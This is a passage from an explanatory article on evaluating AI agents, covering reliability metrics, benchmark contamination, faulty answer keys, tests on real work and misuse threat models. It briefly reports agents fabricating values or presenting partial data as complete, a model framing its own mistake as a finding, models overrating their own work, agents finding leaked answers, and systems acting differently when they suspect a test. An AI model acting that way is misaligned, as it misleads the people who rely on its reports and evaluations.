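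| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that people usually answer correctly but that require an agent to search the web, run code or read files. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. They kept 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

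Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its temperature to zero, which makes it output the most probable next token each time. Causes such as rounding and server load still produced small variations. Developers sometimes need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy, so the study may overstate how consistent agents would be in practice.

The team's online dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has the final figures. Before producing them, the team discovered that agents could sometimes find GAIA's answers in a file stored with the question or on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. The team blocked these routes and fixed a scaffold fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

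### An agent that always fails

If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ of its runs at a task, then:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds and 0 if the runs split evenly. It also scores 1 if every run fails, because (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, so an agent that never solves any task gets a perfect consistency score.

This happens to some extent in the real results. On GAIA, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent solved 12.9% of the tasks and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 79.2%, yet both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. The metric is designed to be separate from accuracy, so it is most useful for comparing agents that are about equally accurate. Pass^k would distinguish these two agents because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

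Outcome consistency is also too high, on average, as an estimate of an agent's underlying behaviour. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent run. Its true consistency is (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0. But five runs can't split evenly, so the measured score is never 0:

| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
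| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

The average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04)/32 = 0.2. The same bias follows from a general formula. With K runs and a true success rate of p, the measured rate p̂ has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/K, so:

expected score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

With p = 0.5 and K = 5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.2. The second term shrinks as the tester adds runs, and it is 0 if the agent always succeeds or always fails.

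The Princeton team chose this formula knowingly. Their earlier version tried to estimate the underlying variation, but it gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, even four successes in five runs. They now say they want to describe the runs they observed. That is reasonable for a record of past results, but a buyer wants to know what the agent will do next. The buyer can remove the bias by replacing a score C with (KC − 1)/(K − 1). On GAIA, this lowers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 0.60 to 0.50 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.84 to 0.80, which widens the gap between them from 0.24 to 0.30.

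The other consistency metrics show that agents tend to use similar actions from run to run but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency of action types and 0.53 for consistency of action order. Its resource score was 0.61. That score is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of a resource divided by its average, so cost, time and number of calls typically varied by about half their average from run to run.

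Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. Whether this variation is a problem depends on how the agent is used. An auditor may need it to follow the same steps every time, while someone brainstorming would want different ideas each time.

### Changed wording, formats and tools

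Each robustness metric is a ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

The researchers count any ratio above 1 as 1. Tern's robustness would be 0.78 for reworded contracts (62% / 80%) and 0.27 for programs it can't run (15% / 55%).

To test prompt robustness, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typos. For environment robustness, they renamed data fields and changed formats, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. For fault robustness, they gave every tool call a 20% chance of a simulated problem, such as a timeout or a server error.

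On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, and all 15 scored at least 0.91 for changes to the environment. Their scores for rephrased prompts varied much more, from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but do worse when a user rephrases a request.

Part of the explanation may be that the fault test was milder than it sounds. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times before passing an error to the agent, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three fail only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. The agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls, and would have an 81% chance of seeing none in ten calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in real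 use. For example, they didn't test what happens when a company reorganises its database.

The paraphrases have a different problem: it is hard to reword a question without changing its difficulty. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. One paraphrase names Paris, so the agent can skip the first step. Another paraphrase could omit a detail that the agent needs. The prompt scores therefore partly reflect how well GPT-4o paraphrased.

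Rewording did little harm to most of the leading models on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often leads to the right one anyway. On GAIA, a similar misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search.

Robustness here is the ratio of an agent's accuracy under changed conditions to its original accuracy, so a weak agent can have a perfect score. One agent solved only 34.4% of the GAIA tasks but scored 1.00 on all three robustness metrics. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88 on prompt robustness but still solved about 70% of the tasks after rewording, about twice as many as the first agent. Evaluators should report both accuracies alongside the ratio.

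Counting every ratio above 1 as 1 also makes robust agents look slightly worse than they are. Suppose rewording has no real effect on an agent, but random variation makes its accuracy 5% higher in half of the tests and 5% lower in the other half. Its average score would be 0.975 instead of 1, because the higher results would count as 1 and the lower ones as 0.95.

The Princeton study used only one scaffold per benchmark, so it couldn't show how robust a model is to a change of scaffold. Changing the scaffold could matter more than any of the changes the study did test. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA's two easier levels and found that the choice of scaffold changed a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points. In the Princeton study, paraphrasing lowered no agent's GAIA score by more than about 16 points.

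### Calibrated but unable to tell success from failure

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after each task to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Many of the more sophisticated methods require access to a model's internal workings, which users of commercial models don't have.

A system is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence, 60% of those where it states 60%, and so on. The researchers sort the results into ten bins by confidence:

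calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of results in bin b and N is the total number. The sum is the average gap between confidence and success.

Discrimination is the probability that the system was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. This is the AUROC, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Ties count as half, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Methodology* page explains.

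The Brier score combines the two. If c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

(Most researchers leave out the "1 −", so that a lower score is better.)

Suppose System C and System D each attempt ten tasks and succeed on seven:

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven successes | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence on the three failures | 70% | 60% |
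| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.89 |

System C is perfectly calibrated, since it reports 70% confidence in each result and is right 70% of the time. This helps a manager estimate how much work staff will have to redo, but not identify which work. System D's percentages are wrong, but anyone who checks the three results with the lowest confidence will catch every failure.

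Calibration has improved a good deal in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The table shows GAIA results for four Google models, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page, and for GPT-5.5. The last column shows the Brier score each agent would have had if, like System C, it had stated its own average accuracy every time. For an accuracy of a, that score is 1 − a(1 − a).

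| | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

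Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model fails much less often, but its confidence gives little indication of which answers are wrong.

All four Gemini models would have had better Brier scores if they had given the same confidence rating every time. Of the five models, only GPT-5.5 scored better than it would have with a constant rating. The last column also shows that a Brier score tends to rise with accuracy even if a system gets no better at predicting its own failures. Greater accuracy alone would account for about half of the improvement from 0.64 to 0.80.

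On τ-bench, most models' confidence gave almost no help in deciding which results to check. GPT-5.2 had a calibration of 0.73 and a discrimination of 0.57, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 did better, at 0.89 and 0.72. These figures are rough because GPT-5.5 failed only about five of the 26 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could shift its discrimination score considerably.

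### Guessing instead of declining to answer

A system can also show that it recognises its limits by declining to answer. Pan and colleagues treat this as reliable behaviour and record a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and refers the question to a person.

A tester can measure this by calculating how often a model guessed on the questions it didn't answer correctly. If a model doesn't answer 100 questions correctly and its guessing rate is 60%, it answered 60 of them wrong and declined to answer the other 40.

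A low rate doesn't necessarily mean few wrong answers. A model that knows 90 of 100 answers and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest gives six wrong answers, as does a model that knows 50 and guesses wrong on 12% of the rest. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and be useless.

Declining to answer also seems to be a different skill from rating finished work. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reported that the model had difficulty telling what it knew from what it didn't. Yet averaged over GAIA and τ-bench, GPT-5.5 had the second-best discrimination of the 15 agents. An agent that has just searched the web has evidence about how well the search went, such as error messages and conflicting sources, while a model that answers a factual question from memory has much less evidence to judge its answer by.

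### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly to mean how often an agent breaks rules during ordinary work and how serious the violations are. On τ-bench, the rules include checking a customer's identity, charging the correct amount, and not making changes that the customer didn't ask for. GPT-4o checks the record of each run for violations, so the scores depend on its judgement. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and if an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most severe violation counts.

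safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The researchers combine consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall score but report safety separately, because rare disasters barely change an average. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of those three dimensions and does something catastrophic in 1% of its tasks. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, so including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85.

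Rabanser and colleagues would instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so that greater consistency can't make up for a decline in safety. But the separate safety score is still an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks and one that causes a catastrophe in 1% both score 0.99, though most companies would much rather employ the first.

It is therefore better to look at compliance and severity separately. GPT-5.5 had a high safety score of 0.96 on τ-bench, but Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports compliance of 0.936 and a harm severity score of 0.40. This means the model broke a rule in about one task in sixteen, with an average severity of 0.6, slightly above the middle level. Newer models break fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation across all models was getting a charge or refund wrong.

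### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

The overall score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that this score has improved only slightly in 24 months, while accuracy has risen quickly. They found moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

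Accuracy and the overall score are hard to compare directly, because the overall score has a much narrower range in practice. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate agent solved under 17% of the tasks but scored 0.69 overall, and the best overall score was only 0.87. It is fairer to compare how much each new model narrows the gap to a perfect score. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash had 61% fewer failures than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its overall score was 38% closer to 1. On τ-bench, the figures were 53% and 50%. Between these two models, reliability improved clearly less than accuracy on GAIA, but almost as much on τ-bench.

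Some people would object that reliability needn't be measured separately, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that is always right is also consistent, and it can truthfully state 100% confidence in every answer.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model, but say current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain so, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models can be equally accurate and still differ in ways that matter. One may always fail on the same tasks, like System A in the earlier example, while the other is like System B. A model can also be very accurate on a benchmark but do much worse when the wording changes slightly.

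The study's own results give the objection some support. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the overall score is about 0.92, so accuracy predicts the overall score fairly well. But accuracy correlates much less with consistency (0.54) and robustness (0.31) than with predictability (0.93). The overall score follows accuracy so closely mainly because predictability varies more between agents than the other two dimensions do, and the Brier score rises with accuracy. The consistency and robustness scores therefore add more information beyond accuracy than the overall score does.

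The objection also becomes stronger for consistency well before a model is perfect. If a model's average accuracy is a, its true outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy, consistency can range from 0.36 (System B) to 1 (System A). At 99%, the minimum is 0.96, so measuring consistency adds little unless even rare failures have serious consequences.

High accuracy does not guarantee robustness or discrimination, which is the ability to assign more confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. A system that succeeds on 99% of carefully written requests could still fail on most misspelled ones. If it is equally confident in every answer, users who receive a hundred results with one error would have to check them all to be sure of finding it.

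## Whether test results hold in real use

A company that wants an agent to deal with real customers has to decide how much to trust a good score with τ-bench's simulated ones.

Whether test results hold in real use depends on two kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. Ecological validity is how well its results carry over from test conditions to ordinary use.

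Jo and Wilson use the example of a program that tests for a rare disease to show why the choice of measure matters. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is 99% accurate but finds no cases. Accuracy therefore has poor construct validity as a measure of how well the program finds the disease.

A test can have one kind of validity without the other. Suppose lawyers agree that Tern's hundred contracts were a fair test of contract review, but a law firm's own contracts arrive as crooked scans with half of the terms in an email thread. The test has construct validity, but its results may not carry over to the firm. A shop could instead score its refund agent by counting complaints in live conversations. The conditions would be realistic, but the test would lack construct validity because an agent that gave everyone a refund would score very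 well.

A seemingly sound test score can mislead if the questions were in the model's training data, the answer key is wrong, the tasks are unlike real work, or the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The test then partly measures memory. Agents can also find the answers during the test, as some did on GAIA before the Princeton team blocked them.

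One way to look for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. GDPval is a public OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, compared scores on the public tasks with scores on its own held-out extension:

| | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
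| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

The drops alone don't prove contamination, because the held-out tasks may be harder. The change in ranking is more suspicious. Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five on the public tasks and the highest on the held-out ones. That could happen if the other four had trained on material resembling the public tasks, but also if Fable 5 is especially good at hard tasks. An evaluator could have professionals attempt both sets, and if they found the two equally difficult, extra difficulty would no longer explain the drops.

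Epoch AI made a similar check with the video game Slay the Spire. The game is nearly a decade old and models' training data contains a lot about it, so Epoch also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. On the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, and the best human players win about 95% of the time there, compared with 85% in the original. But Astra also improved relative to those players, winning about a fifth as often as they did in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel. If it had been relying mainly on what it had learned about the original in training, it should have done worse relative to them in the sequel.

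Evaluators can also set a problem whose solution is too recent for the model to have seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that asks models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. This protection against memorized solutions is temporary, since developers may train later models on the paper.

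### Wrong answer keys

Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because of errors. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes such tasks as having low internal validity, meaning that a mistake or ambiguity in the benchmark makes the result differ from a common-sense reading of the task.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares several ways of finding these tasks in the airline test. In one of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the full record of a failed run, the airline's policy and the answer key. The models were instructed to attribute the failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably satisfied the customer, and a fault in the task best explained the failure. Because this method starts from failed runs, it can't find tasks where bad work passes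 under the answer key.

Faulty keys can change a score substantially. GPT-5.5 solved about 21 of the 26 tasks that the Princeton team kept, or 81%. If agents received no credit on the other 24 tasks, GPT-5.5 would have scored 42% on the full set of 50, and a perfect agent would have scored 52%. This is the worst case, because an agent may still get credit on some faulty tasks.

Errors in the answer key also distort measures of reliability. A task that rejects correct work every time lowers pass^k but receives the maximum score for outcome consistency, because every run has the same result. An agent that is rightly confident in its work will also look overconfident.

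Correcting a benchmark's answer key may change the scores much more than the ranking. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The old version would have worked almost as well for choosing between two models, but it could have given a regulator the wrong answer about whether any model had passed a fixed threshold.

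Automatic checks before release don't catch every faulty task. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark with emotional customers, researchers checked that each task had a reference solution that software could replay. They then reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction. They also had a person complete a selection of the tasks that the models had failed on every trial. This check is useful because a task that no model solves may be very hard or impossible.

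Many published benchmarks would benefit from the same treatment. When Epoch AI announced its latest benchmark reviews in October 2026, it had verified one benchmark and found three flawed. Another four didn't include enough information to judge.

Even with a correct answer key, a tester who checks only final answers may unknowingly give credit to an agent that took a shortcut and happened to be right. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples of shortcuts from CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of published research by running its code. One agent ran into errors and typed made-up values into a file. Another found snowfall data for only some of the ten years it needed and presented the result as the full estimate.

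Epoch AI (2025) found that OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer, consists of simple tasks and that success often depends on how a model interprets ambiguous instructions. A higher score may therefore come from better guesses about what the task writers wanted.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to avoid unrealistic tasks by testing models on work its own staff do. In the October 2026 edition, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

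In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. A score is the percentage of rubric items that the work satisfies, and 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each, but their work would still have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

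A model that scores 65% on a rubric may have done less than 65% of the job, because the items it satisfied may be the easy ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fixing this mistake would mean repeating the experiment, no matter how many other rubric items the work satisfied.

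Epoch AI tested six models again in November, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to rate their own output above better work by people, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

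The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines different subjects, which may partly explain the gap. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, of the previous versions, Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but was 3 points behind Fable in software engineering. Epoch's work test covers five areas, none of them mathematics, so a lead in mathematics might do little for a model's score on that test.

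Benchmarks also tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, whereas Epoch's work often requires judgement. In October, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing useful experiments or deciding what a chart should leave out. Chance could also explain some of the gap, because with 11 equally weighted tasks, going from zero to full marks on one would move the average by 9 points.

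Another test of professional work puts the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but found it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They chose the fields where they expect advanced models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. Both tests use realistic tasks, but success at an AI research organisation may not predict success at a law firm. A buyer should give more weight to the test that is closer to its own work.

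Epoch's choice of tasks also affects how to interpret the result that no model passed. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready, even as it takes over more of the work.

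The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects such as architecture and video animation. Its main figure, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The index gives no partial credit, so an agent that satisfied 82% of a client's requirements on every project could score zero. It measures how much work a client could hand over completely better than Epoch's rubric does, but the rubric shows more clearly how far a model falls short of that.

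### Research tasks at OpenAI

Companies can also measure success on work that people have already handed to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the company's own researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed the following shares of delegated tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
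|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more between kinds of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. An overall success rate of 46% would poorly predict performance on either kind of task.

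These tasks represent real use well, since researchers actually wanted them done. But the researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices changed between March and October. Suppose agents did only these two kinds of task, with success rates fixed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring grew from 10% to 39% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that better models and better delegation could both explain its results.

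We can also roughly compare these figures with METR's time horizons. If we place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through the two October results, success falls to 50% at a task length of about 2 hours 13 minutes, whereas METR found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its newer tasks. The same method gives about 51 minutes for the March results, so the horizon at OpenAI doubled roughly every five months, compared with METR's figure of 3.6 months.

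This calculation is crude, because it uses only two points per month and the mix of tasks changed. OpenAI's researchers may also know their own code well, and so need less time than the professionals METR hires. But METR's tasks have answers that a tester can check, while much research doesn't, and agents may well do much worse on research of that kind. A 27-hour horizon probably doesn't mean that an agent could do half of the three-day jobs in an office.

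Figures from different companies are also hard to compare. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is easier than finishing it alone. Anthropic also weights tasks by working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

### Systems that suspect a test

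If a system behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, its results may not show how it behaves in ordinary use. This is especially damaging for tests of propensity, because the system may behave well only during the test. Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem, since the system may be equally suspicious every time.

### Checking a profile against real work

The most direct evidence that a capability profile is useful would be correct advance predictions about real work. Suppose Tern's tester predicts that Tern will review 80% of a law firm's ordinary contracts correctly and 62% of those with unfamiliar wording. Lawyers at the firm who haven't seen the predictions then check Tern's reviews of 100 contracts of each kind. Chance could easily move the result for unfamiliar wording by nearly 10 points in either direction, so 55% would be compatible with the profile, but 40%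 would be strong evidence against it.

The profile should also predict better than a simpler method. If Tern gets 77% of the contracts right in one group and 58% in the other, the profile's predictions are off by 3 and 4 points. A tester who knew only Tern's original average would have predicted 80% for both groups and been off by 3 and 22 points. If the average had predicted just as well, the firm would not have needed to pay for the profile.

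One firm's results might be a coincidence, so testers would have to repeat the comparison with other systems and other jobs. ADeLe's ratings passed a similar test against rival methods, but only in predicting success on benchmark questions. The disagreement between Epoch's work test and GDPx would make a good trial. A profile that predicted which model would lead on each would deserve more trust than one that explained the results afterwards.

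Which contracts the firm checks also matters. If it uses Tern only for contracts that the profile rates as easy, it won't learn whether Tern would have failed on the others. The firm could instead give Tern a random sample of all its contracts for a month while lawyers keep doing the real reviews. This is expensive, but nobody has to rely on Tern's reviews, which may contain mistakes.

### Evaluation Cards

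Readers can't judge any of these problems if a test report leaves out how the tester ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting system that collects information about benchmarks, test runs and models in one record. This system is separate from Jo and Wilson's proposed "Evaluation Card", on which evaluators would explain their theory of capability.

The newer cards give the full origin of each score. For example, they trace the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on the advanced questions in a smaller set called MATH-500. This lets readers see that the score doesn't cover every benchmark with "MATH" in its name.

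The system also shows four warnings or indicators:

- reproducibility: whether settings such as the prompt and temperature are missing
- completeness: how much of the recommended documentation exists
- provenance: whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and any known risks of the benchmark
- comparability: whether differences in set-up, or disagreement between reports, make scores hard to compare

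Reuel and colleagues applied the system to more than 100,000 results from 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6%. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the recommended documentation was available.

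For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. This rate is worrying, although the few results that several organisations report may not be typical of the rest.

The cards collect most of their information automatically, because earlier systems that relied on evaluators to fill in forms saw little use. This mostly limits them to what somebody has already published. The underlying framework covers contamination and test awareness, but an automatic system can't recover a check that nobody wrote down. Complete documentation also doesn't make a test valid. A card for the original τ-bench airline test could list every prompt and setting and still report scores based on 24 faulty tasks.

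## The conditions that make misuse likely

Even an accurate capability score isn't enough to predict whether anyone will use the capability to do harm. Tern finds the flaw in 55% of programs, but whether criminals will use it for break-ins also depends on things evaluators can't learn by testing Tern alone: how many people want to break into those programs, whether they could manage without Tern, and whether the company that sells Tern would notice them.

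NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of a set of voluntary guidelines, treats a model's capabilities as only one element of misuse risk. Serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few, while the rest may require equipment, a way to distribute something, or dealings with other people. Criminals may also have other tools that suit them better.

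### Six conditions

Suppose a chatbot can write convincing messages for a scam in which the sender pretends to be a relative in trouble. Whether this leads to more stolen money depends on six conditions:

- an actor with a motive: somebody has to want the money enough to risk prison
- existing skill and tools: a fluent con artist gains little from better wording, while someone who barely speaks the victim's language may gain a lot
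- access: the actor needs an account with the company that runs the chatbot, or a copy of the model
- safeguards: the developer may have trained the model to refuse, or may watch for suspicious accounts, and the actor has to get past these measures
- the bottleneck, which is the step that currently stops the actor: if the hard part is collecting the money without being traced, better messages won't help
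- society's defences: banks delay unusual payments, and relatives ring back to check

A threat model combines these conditions into an account of who might cause a particular harm, how they would do it, and what the AI would contribute. NIST asks developers to write several such accounts, which it calls threat profiles, before they train a model. Each profile names the actor, the chain of tasks, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. One capability may need more than one profile, because a criminal gang and a government would use a model's ability to find software flaws in different ways.

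CSIS explains the same idea with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as money, expertise, staff and materials. AI adds rungs, but the actor still has to supply any that are missing. For example, a model can write propaganda but can't provide an audience that trusts it.

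AI can help capable actors more than unskilled ones, even though the unskilled have more to learn. Nuclear weapons are an example. A model can't give an ordinary person enriched uranium or a factory, so its advice leaves that person about as far from a weapon as before. A state gains more because it already has nearly everything else it needs. CSIS cites the researchers David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI could lower technical barriers for states that already have scientists, industry and civilian nuclear plants.

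Help with the bottleneck can raise a beginner's chance of success more than help with all the other steps combined. Suppose a fraud has four steps, and a beginner has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three and a 2% chance of completing the fourth. The whole fraud succeeds about 1.5% of the time. An AI that makes the first three steps certain raises this only to 2%. An AI that helps only with the fourth step, raising its chance from 2% to 20%, brings the total to about 15%. The second AI would be far more useful to the fraudster, even though the first would pass more items on a capability checklist.

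### Marginal risk and uplift

Marginal risk is the misuse risk that a model adds to what would exist without it. It differs from uplift, the gain in what a person can achieve. According to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), human uplift studies measure how AI affects human performance relative to a status quo, typically by giving the AI to a randomly chosen part of the group.

A system can provide a lot of uplift but pose very little marginal risk. For example, if a model made people five times better at forging tickets for a railway that closed in 1950, almost nobody would have a reason to use that ability. Slight uplift per person can also create high marginal risk if a great many people use the system.

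Both measures depend on the baseline. NIST recommends counting the alternatives that a malicious person already has, including other AI models. This makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because holding it back won't remove its competitors. But this baseline can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose six models come out one after another, and each raises a fraudster's chance of success by half a percentage point, taking it from 2% to 5%. An evaluator who compares each model with the previous one will find six small increases and may never report that the chance has more than doubled. Evaluators can avoid this by also comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before the first model came out.

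The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among AI developers, describes three ways to judge whether a model would increase the risk of severe harm:

- A relative capability assessment compares the model with an earlier one. If it is weaker than a model that the developer considered safe without safeguards, the developer may conclude that it is safe too.
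- A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can do the particular thing that experts believe is holding attackers back.
- A threat simulation has people work through a large part of a harmless imitation of the attack, with and without the model, and compares how often they succeed.

Relative assessments are cheap because they mostly use benchmarks, and they suit models that are well behind the leaders. For a more capable model, the developer can look for a remaining bottleneck and, if it finds none, run a simulation. A bottleneck assessment is only as good as the experts' choice of bottleneck. A simulation doesn't depend on that choice, but it costs much more, and for the worst harms it has to leave out a good deal to be safe.

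CSIS would have an evaluation report more than a success rate. Besides the actor, the actor's existing resources and the bottleneck, it should state the following:

- the harmful outcome in question and the level at which it counts as achieved
- the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical obstacles that remain
- whether the same capability could also help defenders

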